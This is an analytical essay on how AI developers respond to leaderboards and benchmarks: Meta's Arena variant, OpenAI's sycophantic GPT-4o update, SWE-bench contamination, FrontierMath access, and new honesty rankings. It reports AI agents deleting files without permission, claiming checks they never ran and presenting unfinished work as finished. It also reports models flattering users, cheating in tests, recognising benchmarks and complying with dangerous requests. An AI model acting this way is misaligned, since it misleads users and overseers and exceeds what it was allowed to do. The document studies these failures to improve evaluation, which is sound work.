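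People who worked on products trusted benchmarks less. A low score could stop a model, but a high score did not guarantee its launch. One engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" to a project. A software developer had never seen anyone make a critical decision because of a benchmark, and a venture capitalist dismissed public benchmarking as propaganda. Most of the people working on products wanted tests that resembled their customers' work, and several built their own.

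The most revealing account came from a research scientist who designed safety tests at a company preparing models for release. When a score fell, colleagues looked for the mistake and sometimes worked late to get another version of the model ready before the launch. The scientist's team avoided combining its results into one figure because an improvement in one often came with a decline in another. This frustrated the developers, who wanted "a single number to optimize". The scores changed what people worked on, and they apparently measured safety. However, the company needed its own tests for its own safety policy, so the pressure came from inside the company and not from a public ranking.

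Neither set of interviews can establish how the leading AI developers make decisions. Sadeghi and colleagues spoke only to students and postdoctoral researchers. Hardy and colleagues list their interviewees' job titles but not their employers, so it is unclear whether any worked at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The law school studies were much stronger in this respect, because deans and admissions staff described choices they made themselves.

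### Whether developers are becoming alike

The case for isomorphism, in which developers come to resemble one another, is strongest when it concerns their methods. Several developers began adding practice questions to pretraining at about the same time, and academic reviewers push researchers to make the same comparisons. Leaderboards probably contributed, but developers hire from a shared pool of researchers, who could have spread these habits without them.

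The case is weaker for the finished models. Their overall scores have moved closer together, but developers that improve at different speeds can reach the same level without imitating each other. The models still have different strengths, although these differences don't always last. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* compares scores on a coding benchmark with scores on difficult science questions. Up to March 2026, Google's models did 5.5 points better on science than their coding scores predicted, and Anthropic's did 6.9 points worse. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which did 2.9 points better than predicted. These differences are smaller than the typical error of about 8 points in predicting a single model's score, so they may reflect changing priorities or chance.

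A stronger test would check whether models converge faster on ranked abilities than on unranked qualities. Raman and colleagues' data can't provide this comparison because Arena ranks models in all of its categories. The recent results on cheating by agents fit the prediction, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon had similar LiveBench scores but cheated at very different rates. Those figures cover only one point in time, so researchers would need several years of cheating rates to find out whether developers are converging more slowly on honesty than on ranked abilities.

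## Documented cases of developers responding to scores

Company statements, a leaked memo and insiders' accounts have made public a few decisions by leading AI companies about what to launch. Interviews with people who use benchmarks don't reveal how such decisions are made. In four cases, the evidence is enough to examine what the developer was trying to improve, who decided, whether a score was the reason, and what harm followed.

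### Meta's special version of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta claimed the best performance for the cost and cited an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". Researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that this was not the downloadable version. According to a copy of The Verge's report, *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, Meta described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

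Arena published more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons involving Meta's Maverick model. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMSYS had found that longer answers tend to win votes. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked above it.

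Arena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the old rules did not specifically forbid custom versions. Meta had also put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. The worst Meta did was therefore to advertise one model with another's score. Anyone who chose Maverick for its Arena rank got a model that voters liked much less. Nobody has shown that the Arena version was less truthful than the released one.

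Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied this and said the company would never do so. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later spoke to the Financial Times as he was leaving the company. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the scores "were fudged a little bit". LeCun said the team used different versions of the model for different tests to get better scores. Both men could be right, because choosing a version for each test is selective publication and doesn't require training on the questions.

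The evidence that Meta wanted a higher rank is strong. Meta advertised the Arena score of a more conversational version of its chatbot but released a different version. If it had made the chatbot more conversational simply to please users, it would have had every reason to release that version. The 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues attributed to Meta in the month before the launch also fit LeCun's account. It is still unclear who made the decision. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved, which suggests that Zuckerberg had not approved it.

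### OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, telling one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. It also encouraged users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several things, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. For this update it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

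*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose a new version of ChatGPT. OpenAI made many candidates, picked the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those with a sample of users. People preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it the next day. OpenAI launched HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it "felt off".

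Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The testers' doubts carried less weight because they had no score to support them against the favourable ones.

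OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the launch and began restoring the previous version on Monday. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of trade-off.

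Reporters have linked ChatGPT's sycophancy to serious harms, but the HH update was in use for only a few days and can't account for most of them. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI says it is unclear how far AI caused such crises and how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

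OpenAI says it launched HH because users reacted positively to it, and that this was "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, though OpenAI has not named the person who made the final decision. The company based its decision on private figures, such as users' preferences and how often they came back. A developer can therefore train a model to please people even when this makes it less accurate, without any public ranking, as the experiments on human approval suggest.

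OpenAI then promised to hold back launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user figures looked good. It had previously tested for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also added sycophancy tests and planned a trial phase for volunteers.

### How Arena influenced OpenAI

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner and colleagues, who spoke to people who had worked on GPT-4o. Early versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on users' preferences hardly improved on its internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put one on Arena anonymously, it did far better than expected. GPT-4o's success with users encouraged engineers to rely on the same kind of feedback in later updates, although some staff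 had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

The OpenAI case is unusually direct evidence of how a leaderboard can affect development. The Arena votes gave OpenAI a reason to continue with a method that its internal tests did little to support. However, OpenAI also saw more people using ChatGPT every day, and it might have kept the method for that reason alone. The account comes from anonymous sources.

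In December 2025, a month after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on Arena, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them to improve ChatGPT by making better use of users' feedback, which he thought would raise its score on the leaderboard. As an example of what he wanted, he wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". He moved staff to this work and told them to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks.

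OpenAI was also losing market share at the time, so Altman might have given much the same order without Arena. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interprets the memo as a decision to accept more sycophancy in return for more use. OpenAI denies this, saying it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence and that it balances the feedback with expert review.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

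Developers can also respond to a benchmark by abandoning it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. For each problem, a model reads a description of a fault and changes the code to fix it, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older one and remove the faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same.

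OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details the description never mentioned. One test failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, even if the program worked. Another problem described one bug, but its tests checked for fixes to three.

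These faults limit how high a model can legitimately score. If 59.4% of 138 problems are faulty, that is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%. Scores could not have risen much further unless models passed faulty problems, which they could hardly do without guessing or already knowing what the hidden tests required.

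OpenAI found signs that models had already seen some of the benchmark's problems or solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned an option that the hidden test required and correctly recalled which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced parts of some original problems or solutions. Gemini did so for one problem after seeing only its identification number.

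None of this shows that a developer trained on the benchmark deliberately. The leak could easily have been accidental, because the problems and their solutions are on public websites that developers commonly use for training. But the leak made the scores misleading for buyers and for OpenAI, which uses estimates of coding ability in its policy on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had longer and more realistic tasks and fewer signs of leaks. Within eight months, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

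| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks that OpenAI examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Faulty tasks found | 82 | 200 by AI agents under human supervision, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 27% to 34% |
| Best score | 80.9% | 80.3% |

About 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, so scoring above 70% should have been hard. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes came from lenient tests that accepted incomplete solutions, but by the engineers' count, such tests affected only 9.4% of the benchmark. The rest may have come from good guesses, leaked information or reviewers who were too quick to call a task broken.

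OpenAI's motives were probably mixed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9% when OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, so OpenAI was giving up a benchmark it was not leading. But it also published detailed evidence against its own model and later admitted that its recommended replacement was faulty too. OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for AI, rather than adapt from old code changes, but did not name a new standard test. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes the retirement as the most visible example of problems researchers had reported for years.

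### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A developer that pays for a benchmark may gain an advantage before anyone runs the test. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, a record. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the work only after that announcement.

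In January 2025 a contractor on the project complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. Epoch AI had told them to keep the problems strictly confidential, and they had assumed that no AI company would see them. Epoch AI later stated in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems, and all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing.

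Epoch AI gave slightly different explanations for its silence. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI first replied that the contract had prevented it from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access. In its later statement, Epoch AI said it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if Epoch AI was free to mention a company but not to name it, and Besiroglu did say that some contributors had heard that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI accepted that it should have told all of them and negotiated harder for openness.

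Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because outsiders can't easily check it and developers often train on test data without noticing. Other critics pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. If it tested many experimental models on FrontierMath and kept the methods that raised the score, it would have an advantage over rivals that could not do the same. An OpenAI employee said that the company had not used the data to guide o3's development.

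This case is the weakest of the four as evidence that a developer chased a score, because nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access to FrontierMath solutions. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the o3 result was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. The people harmed were the contributors, some of whom might have refused to take part, and readers who believed in November and December that FrontierMath was an independent test.

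Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. It now states on its FrontierMath page that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, a later set of harder problems, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. In June 2026 Epoch AI also released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

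### Recent launches and developers that accepted a lower score

Launches in the second half of 2026 raised similar suspicions but left less evidence. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the results that developers published in early September, when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within a week. By those figures, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubts this ranking because the companies revealed little about the prompts, tools and number of attempts behind their scores. These gaps make the comparison unreliable, but they don't show that Meta or anyone else set out to mislead. Some 2026 models recited benchmark answers, which is firmer evidence of leaks but doesn't show who made which decisions either.

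There are few documented cases of a developer knowingly giving up rank to make a model more accurate. The release of gpt-5-thinking-mini comes close, since the model guessed less than o4-mini and so scored slightly lower on SimpleQA. But a lower score on one test is a small sacrifice if the model does better on most others.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had made less agreeable. Platformer reported that GPT-5 seemed to hallucinate less, and experts who compared the two models for the safety group Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems. Many users nevertheless found it cold, and Fortune (2025) reported that it was compared to an "overworked secretary". Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. In October, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and OpenAI set a goal of 5% more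 daily users by the end of the year.

Customers, not a leaderboard, pressured OpenAI to reverse course. Part of their anger was about losing a familiar product without notice, so it doesn't prove that people prefer flattery to accuracy. But a developer that ignored public rankings would still face pressure from the same users.

A developer that ignores a leaderboard is even harder to identify. Claude Fable 5.2's eighth place on Arena's Text list could mean that Anthropic cares little about winning casual conversations, or that it tried to win them and failed.

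### Why the known cases are mostly failures

These cases became public because something went wrong. Outsiders caught Meta partly because they could download Maverick and compare it with the Arena version. If the model had been available only through Meta's own service, the difference would have been much harder to prove. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within hours, but they might never have noticed a small rise in confident errors. The FrontierMath arrangement might have stayed obscure longer if o3 had scored badly.

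Suppose developers game a leaderboard in 10 of 100 launches and the public finds out about five of those. Reporters also investigate two of the 90 fair launches, so the public record contains seven cases, five of which involve gaming. The record would look the same if developers had gamed 40 launches and the public had found out about five of those. Counting scandals therefore can't show how common gaming is, and the true rate could be higher or lower than the record suggests.

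Good responses to a leaderboard are also less likely to become news. If a low coding score leads a developer to find and fix a real weakness, the result looks like ordinary progress. A team that rejects a popular but less truthful version before launch has no reason to announce the decision, and might not want customers to know the version existed. To measure how often each kind of response happens, researchers would need internal records from a representative set of launches, including the rejected versions and their scores.

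## What happened when honesty and reliability were ranked

Good responses to rankings are rarely reported, so we can't tell from documented cases whether leaderboard operators could improve models by ranking a quality that developers had neglected. A fair test would measure several developers' models, publish the results for some of them, and later measure all of them again. Nobody seems to have done this for honesty. Two researchers came close to such a test, but for the accuracy of facial analysis on people with darker skin.

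### Companies that an audit named and companies it left out

In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added products from Amazon and Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

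| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

The three named companies cut their errors on this group by 18 to 30 percentage points, and the two unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos, both did worse than any of them. This is the best evidence that publishing a bad score can make developers fix a neglected fault. But Raji and Buolamwini measured Amazon and Kairos only once, so those two might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. They also used the same photographs both times, so they could not rule out that a company had tuned its product to those photographs.

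The fix also required few trade-offs from the companies, because reducing errors on darker-skinned women improved overall accuracy. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the two kinds of work did not compete. Companies can have less reason to improve honesty, because benchmarks that mark answers only right or wrong penalise admitting ignorance, and voters may prefer flattery.

### Scoring developers on what they disclose

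The Foundation Model Transparency Index has run for longer. Researchers at Stanford and other universities started it in October 2023 to score developers on how much they reveal about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users. It measures companies' openness, not their models' honesty, but it shows how developers react to being ranked on a quality that brings few customers. Six developers appear in all three editions.

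| Developer | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all developers in the edition | 37 | 58 | 40 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from contact with the developers. The researchers had searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked developers to submit reports. The average developer disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The public learned more as a result, but because the researchers had requested the reports, the rise doesn't show that a ranking alone would have made developers more open.

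The researchers then changed the indicators and made them more demanding, which explains part of the fall in 2025 but not why the order changed so much. Meta, which had published a detailed technical report for Llama 3 but none for Llama 4, went from first to last among these six. IBM, which joined in 2024 with 64 points, scored 95 on the new indicators. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, so openness is probably worth more to it than to a company competing for chatbot users. A ranking seems to have lasting influence only on developers that have another reason to want a high place.

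### A test that subtracts points for wrong answers

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention counts as zero, which is the penalty rule with a threshold of 0.5. The score runs from −100 to 100:

$$\text{score} = \%\,\text{right} - \%\,\text{wrong}$$

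A model that refused every question would score 0. At launch, only three of the models tested scored higher, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, answered 53% of the questions correctly, more than its rivals, but it rarely abstained on the rest and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 50%. For a model that gets 53% right, that change alone raises the score from 53 − 0.88 × 47, or about 12, to 53 − 0.50 × 47, or about 30. After Gemini 4 Argon's release in September 2026, Artificial Analysis again credited part of its gain on the Intelligence Index to fewer hallucinations.

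The timing is consistent with the test having influenced Google, but it isn't strong evidence. Three months is a short time for a developer to notice a new benchmark, change its training and release the result, and Google had other reasons to want fewer false statements. The incentive to reduce them grew in January 2026, when Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index. Even a developer that cared only about its headline rank could then improve it by teaching a model to abstain.

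Developers have been slower to advertise such results. In *The missing column*, the blogger fargento looked for a figure that would let buyers compare the alignment of different companies' models, meaning how well they act as people intend. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 compares it with rivals from OpenAI and Google on coding and tool use, but the alignment chart further down covers only Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* opens by calling the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", but the scores in that opening are for mathematics, puzzles and finding ways to exploit software. Buyers can use launch announcements to compare how well different developers' models program, but not how readily they admit ignorance.

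Even a factuality leaderboard can reward guessing, which it ought to discourage. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced four factuality benchmarks, including one of trivia questions that models must answer without searching the web. Kaggle runs the tests and keeps some questions private, which makes them harder to train on. But the overall score is average accuracy, so a wrong guess on a trivia question scores no worse than no answer.

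### Adding factual accuracy to Arena's votes

Arena began ranking factual accuracy in July 2026 because voters seldom check what they read. Its software takes a random sample of votes and extracts the separate factual claims from both answers. Search agents then estimate how likely each claim is to be true. If the claims in answer A have an average probability $p_A$ of being true and those in answer B have $p_B$, the comparison counts as a win for A to the extent of

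$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(p_A - p_B)/T}}$$

where $T$ is a constant that sets how much a given gap matters. If $T$ were 0.1, an answer averaging 0.95 against one averaging 0.85 would earn 0.73 of a win. Arena combines these results with people's votes in a single Bradley–Terry calculation, and by default gives factuality a quarter of the weight.

Abstaining does not hurt a model on the factual side of the score. If only one of two answers makes claims that the agents can check, that answer ties when its claims are true on the whole and loses when they are false. An unhelpful model would still lose people's votes, which make up the other three-quarters of the score.

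Arena checked over 2 million claims, and about 87% of those in ordinary text conversations were true. Because most of the models dated from before this ranking, the results show how developers had behaved while Arena ranked only popularity. Nearly every developer's models had become more popular with voters, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more factual. Google's and Anthropic's had stayed at about the same level for a year, and the most factual Gemini models were still the 2.5 series. SpaceXAI's Grok became much less factual with version 4.1 and then recovered.

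These findings support the prediction that developers neglect what a leaderboard leaves out, in the relative sense that popularity improved faster than factuality. OpenAI improved on both, so this neglect was not inevitable. Other leaderboards, including Google's own, measured factuality during that year, yet Google did not progress steadily by Arena's measure. Gemini's gains on AA-Omniscience are compatible with this result because that benchmark consists of hard questions and rewards a model for declining them, while Arena checks the claims a model makes in everyday conversations, where it may seldom need to decline.

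The new ranking's effect on developers will take longer to appear and may be small. Arena launched it as an option that visitors had to switch on, so the default list still ranked models by votes alone.

### Ranking agents by what they do without permission

Factual claims are only part of honesty. On 8 October 2026 Arena launched its Alignment Index, which ranks models by how they behave as agents in users' real work. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* names three of the failures it tracks:

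- unauthorised actions, such as deleting files without permission
- false attribution, which would presumably include the case of the agent that invented 16 answers and saved them as its user's decisions
- deceptive completion, which means presenting work as finished when it is not.

The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers and that alignment had improved from one generation of models to the next. The leading models still deleted files without asking and claimed to have run checks that they had not. The improvement came before the index, so it must have had other causes, such as customers' complaints, developers' own tests or a general gain in ability.

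The honesty and reliability ranking differs from the ranking for programming. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 was second on Arena's Coding Index, while GPT-6.1 Sol was only 13th. A developer can therefore do well on both lists, but a buyer who chose by coding score alone would have overlooked GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best-behaved models.

Real sessions have a big advantage over invented scenarios, because people bring their own files and deadlines. Arena also assigns models to agent sessions at random, so a model's results don't depend on which users prefer it. But serious failures are rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the review of real coding sessions, found severe overselling in 1.8% of them. If Arena's sessions were similar, each of the 27 models would have had about 3,300 sessions and 60 such failures. Two models would then have to differ by roughly 0.6 percentage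 points, a third of the overall rate, before Arena could be confident that one was better.

Grok 4.7 shows how much the choice of sessions matters. It was near the top of Arena's index in October, yet it cheated in about half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests two months later. Both results could be right, because Gray Swan's scenarios are more likely to lead agents to cheat than ordinary work is. Arena's figure may be a reasonable guide for routine work, but Gray Swan's is more relevant to a user who plans to leave an agent alone with a difficult task. Developers, like business schools, can still advertise whichever ranking suits them.

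### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, tests whether models are consistently right, using 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they also had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%.

A model can show a fall of that size without having any special weakness. If it is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, it will get a question right five times in a row 86% of the time. The 97% figure is the relevant one for a user who asks once, but the 86% figure is a better guide to how often someone will have to fix a mistake at a company that runs the same step thousands of times a day.

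The same gap appears in agents. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* compares how often an agent succeeds at least once in several tries with how often it succeeds in all of them, and finds a substantial difference for every model. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each of five independent tries would almost certainly succeed at least once, but would succeed all five times only 59% of the time. The tracker also finds that recent models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate than before, but that they have not consistently improved at predicting which tasks they will fail. A model that reports 80% confidence before every task can be well calibrated on average and still give its user no way to tell when to check its work.

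Repeated attempts also matter for safety. On 3 December 2026 Arena published a first ranking of agents' willingness to carry out dangerous requests, covering 15 open-weight models. According to 凤凰网, Arena took 735 requests from real conversations, including attempts at fraud and hacking, and gave each one to every model five times in a sandbox with no internet connection. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied with 28.8% of requests at least once in five attempts. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the worst model, these figures were 44.2% and 68.3%. If its attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 95%, so the model was fairly consistent about which requests it refused. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing.

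Operators can also mismeasure reliability by defining it badly. Until September, Arena's score for "steerability" recorded only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90%, while one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it would score zero, although most users would prefer the second. Arena's score for command-line errors was similarly flawed because it measured how quickly an agent recovered and gave no credit for avoiding errors. Arena changed both scores within two weeks, and many models' scores shifted after the second change. Checking whether developers responded to a reliability ranking requires scoring old and new models by the same definition, and Arena has promised to recalculate past scores for this purpose.

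*Humanity's First Exam* and Arena's safety ranking are too new for developers to have released models in response. Their first results can serve as the baseline that Raji and Buolamwini lacked for Amazon and Kairos.

### Whether safety scores mostly measure capability

Even a clear rise in scores after a ranking began might not mean that developers had worked on honesty. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a single measure of their general capability. Many of the safety scores rose and fell with capability, including those on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could therefore make a model bigger and present the resulting rise in its "safety" score as progress on safety.

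The objection is a good reason to distrust some benchmarks, but it applies less to others. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures unethical behaviour in text-based games. They later built MASK, a benchmark that first elicits a model's beliefs and then tests whether the model contradicts them under pressure. More capable models had more accurate beliefs on this test but were no more honest about them.

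In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios that put them under pressure to behave badly. In one, for example, a user claims to be an expert to get a flawed business plan approved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counted as a pass. Newer models usually passed more often than their predecessors.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
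|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet, 79.9% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 90.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 64.0% | GPT-5.2, 87.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62.4% | Gemini 3.0 Pro, 70.9% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, 54.9% | Llama 4 Maverick, 57.4% |

Models that behaved well in one respect tended to behave well in the others, and Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment is largely a single quality, much like general ability. That does not answer Ren and colleagues, because the same pattern would appear if cleverer models handled every scenario better. But size and general ability evidently don't determine the result. Mistral Large 3 came last with 42.8%, below two smaller models from the same company, and GPT-5 Mini, a small model, beat Gemini 3.0 Pro by 8 points. Differences in how developers train their models may also matter.

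The judge may be a source of error because it was a Claude model, and Claude models took first, second and fourth place. Petrova and Burden found negligible favouritism, and the judge's scores on 50 scenarios correlated strongly with people's (0.84). But the judge and people agreed much less about why a reply was bad, so a developer that trained against the judge's stated objections might fix things that people don't mind.

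A score that follows capability can still be useful to buyers. Someone who wants fewer false statements benefits whether the model became more careful or just learned more facts. But judging whether a ranking worked requires knowing which of these happened, because capability would have risen without the ranking.

### Gaming a test of honesty

A model can easily raise its rank on AA-Omniscience by being cautious. At launch, a model that refused every question would have outranked most of the others. Arena's method has a less obvious weakness, because it averages over the claims in an answer. An answer with four claims, one of them false, averages about 0.75. Adding six obvious truths raises the average to 0.9 without removing the false claim. Voters also tend to prefer longer answers, so the padding would not necessarily lose votes.

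Operators can reduce both problems by measuring helpfulness alongside honesty, as Arena does, and by counting false claims as well as averaging them. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy next to the hallucination rate, so readers can see whether a model is answering more questions correctly or only declining more of them. A model that refused every question would now finish about 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

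Models may also behave well because they recognise a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to do when a single added line mentioned a benchmark. An honesty ranking could make this worse if developers select the versions that score best, since a version that recognises the test would score as well as one that is honest everywhere. fargento considers gaming especially dangerous in alignment benchmarks because it makes an unsafe model look safe, whereas gaming a coding benchmark leaves the buyer with a weaker programmer than advertised.

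fargento's reply is that the alternative is worse, because without public scores people have to trust private figures that only the developer can see. This is persuasive as long as outsiders can compare the public score with something else. Arena's sessions are useful for that purpose because they contain real tasks, which give a model fewer clues than an invented scenario, although it could still learn to recognise Arena's tools. If a developer's models stopped cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios but went on claiming unperformed checks in users' sessions, they would probably have learned to recognise the test.

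## Rules and institutions that could change what leaderboards reward

Operators already know how to fix many of the faults in their leaderboards. Arena, for instance, has the scores of the private variants it has tested and could publish them. But every remedy makes the operator lose money, customers or useful information, and developers would adapt to it.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Main cost | How developers might adapt |
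|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score | Selective publication | Meta's 27 variants, simulations of picking the best | Exposes unreleased products | Test elsewhere first |
| Limit the number of variants | Lucky scores, selective publication | Statistical theory, Arena's own simulation | Less feedback for developers | Test elsewhere first |
| Rank only the released model | Special versions for the leaderboard | Maverick's 32nd place | Repeat tests after release | Change the model or its instructions later |
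| Hide and refresh questions | Training on the test set | Recited answers, lower scores on altered tasks | New questions, less outside checking | Train on the test task |
| Subtract points for errors | Guessing | Experiments on four leading models | Agreeing on the penalty | Abstain only when a question mentions a penalty |
| Repeat each question | Unreliable answers | Fall from about 97% to 86% on easy questions | Several times the computing cost | Make answers less random, which may be a real improvement |
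| Show separate scores | Neglect of unranked qualities | Theory, and slow progress on factuality at Arena | No clear winner | Advertise the best score |
| Set retirement dates | Leaked or nearly solved tests | SWE-bench Verified | Breaks long-run comparisons | Prepare for the replacement |

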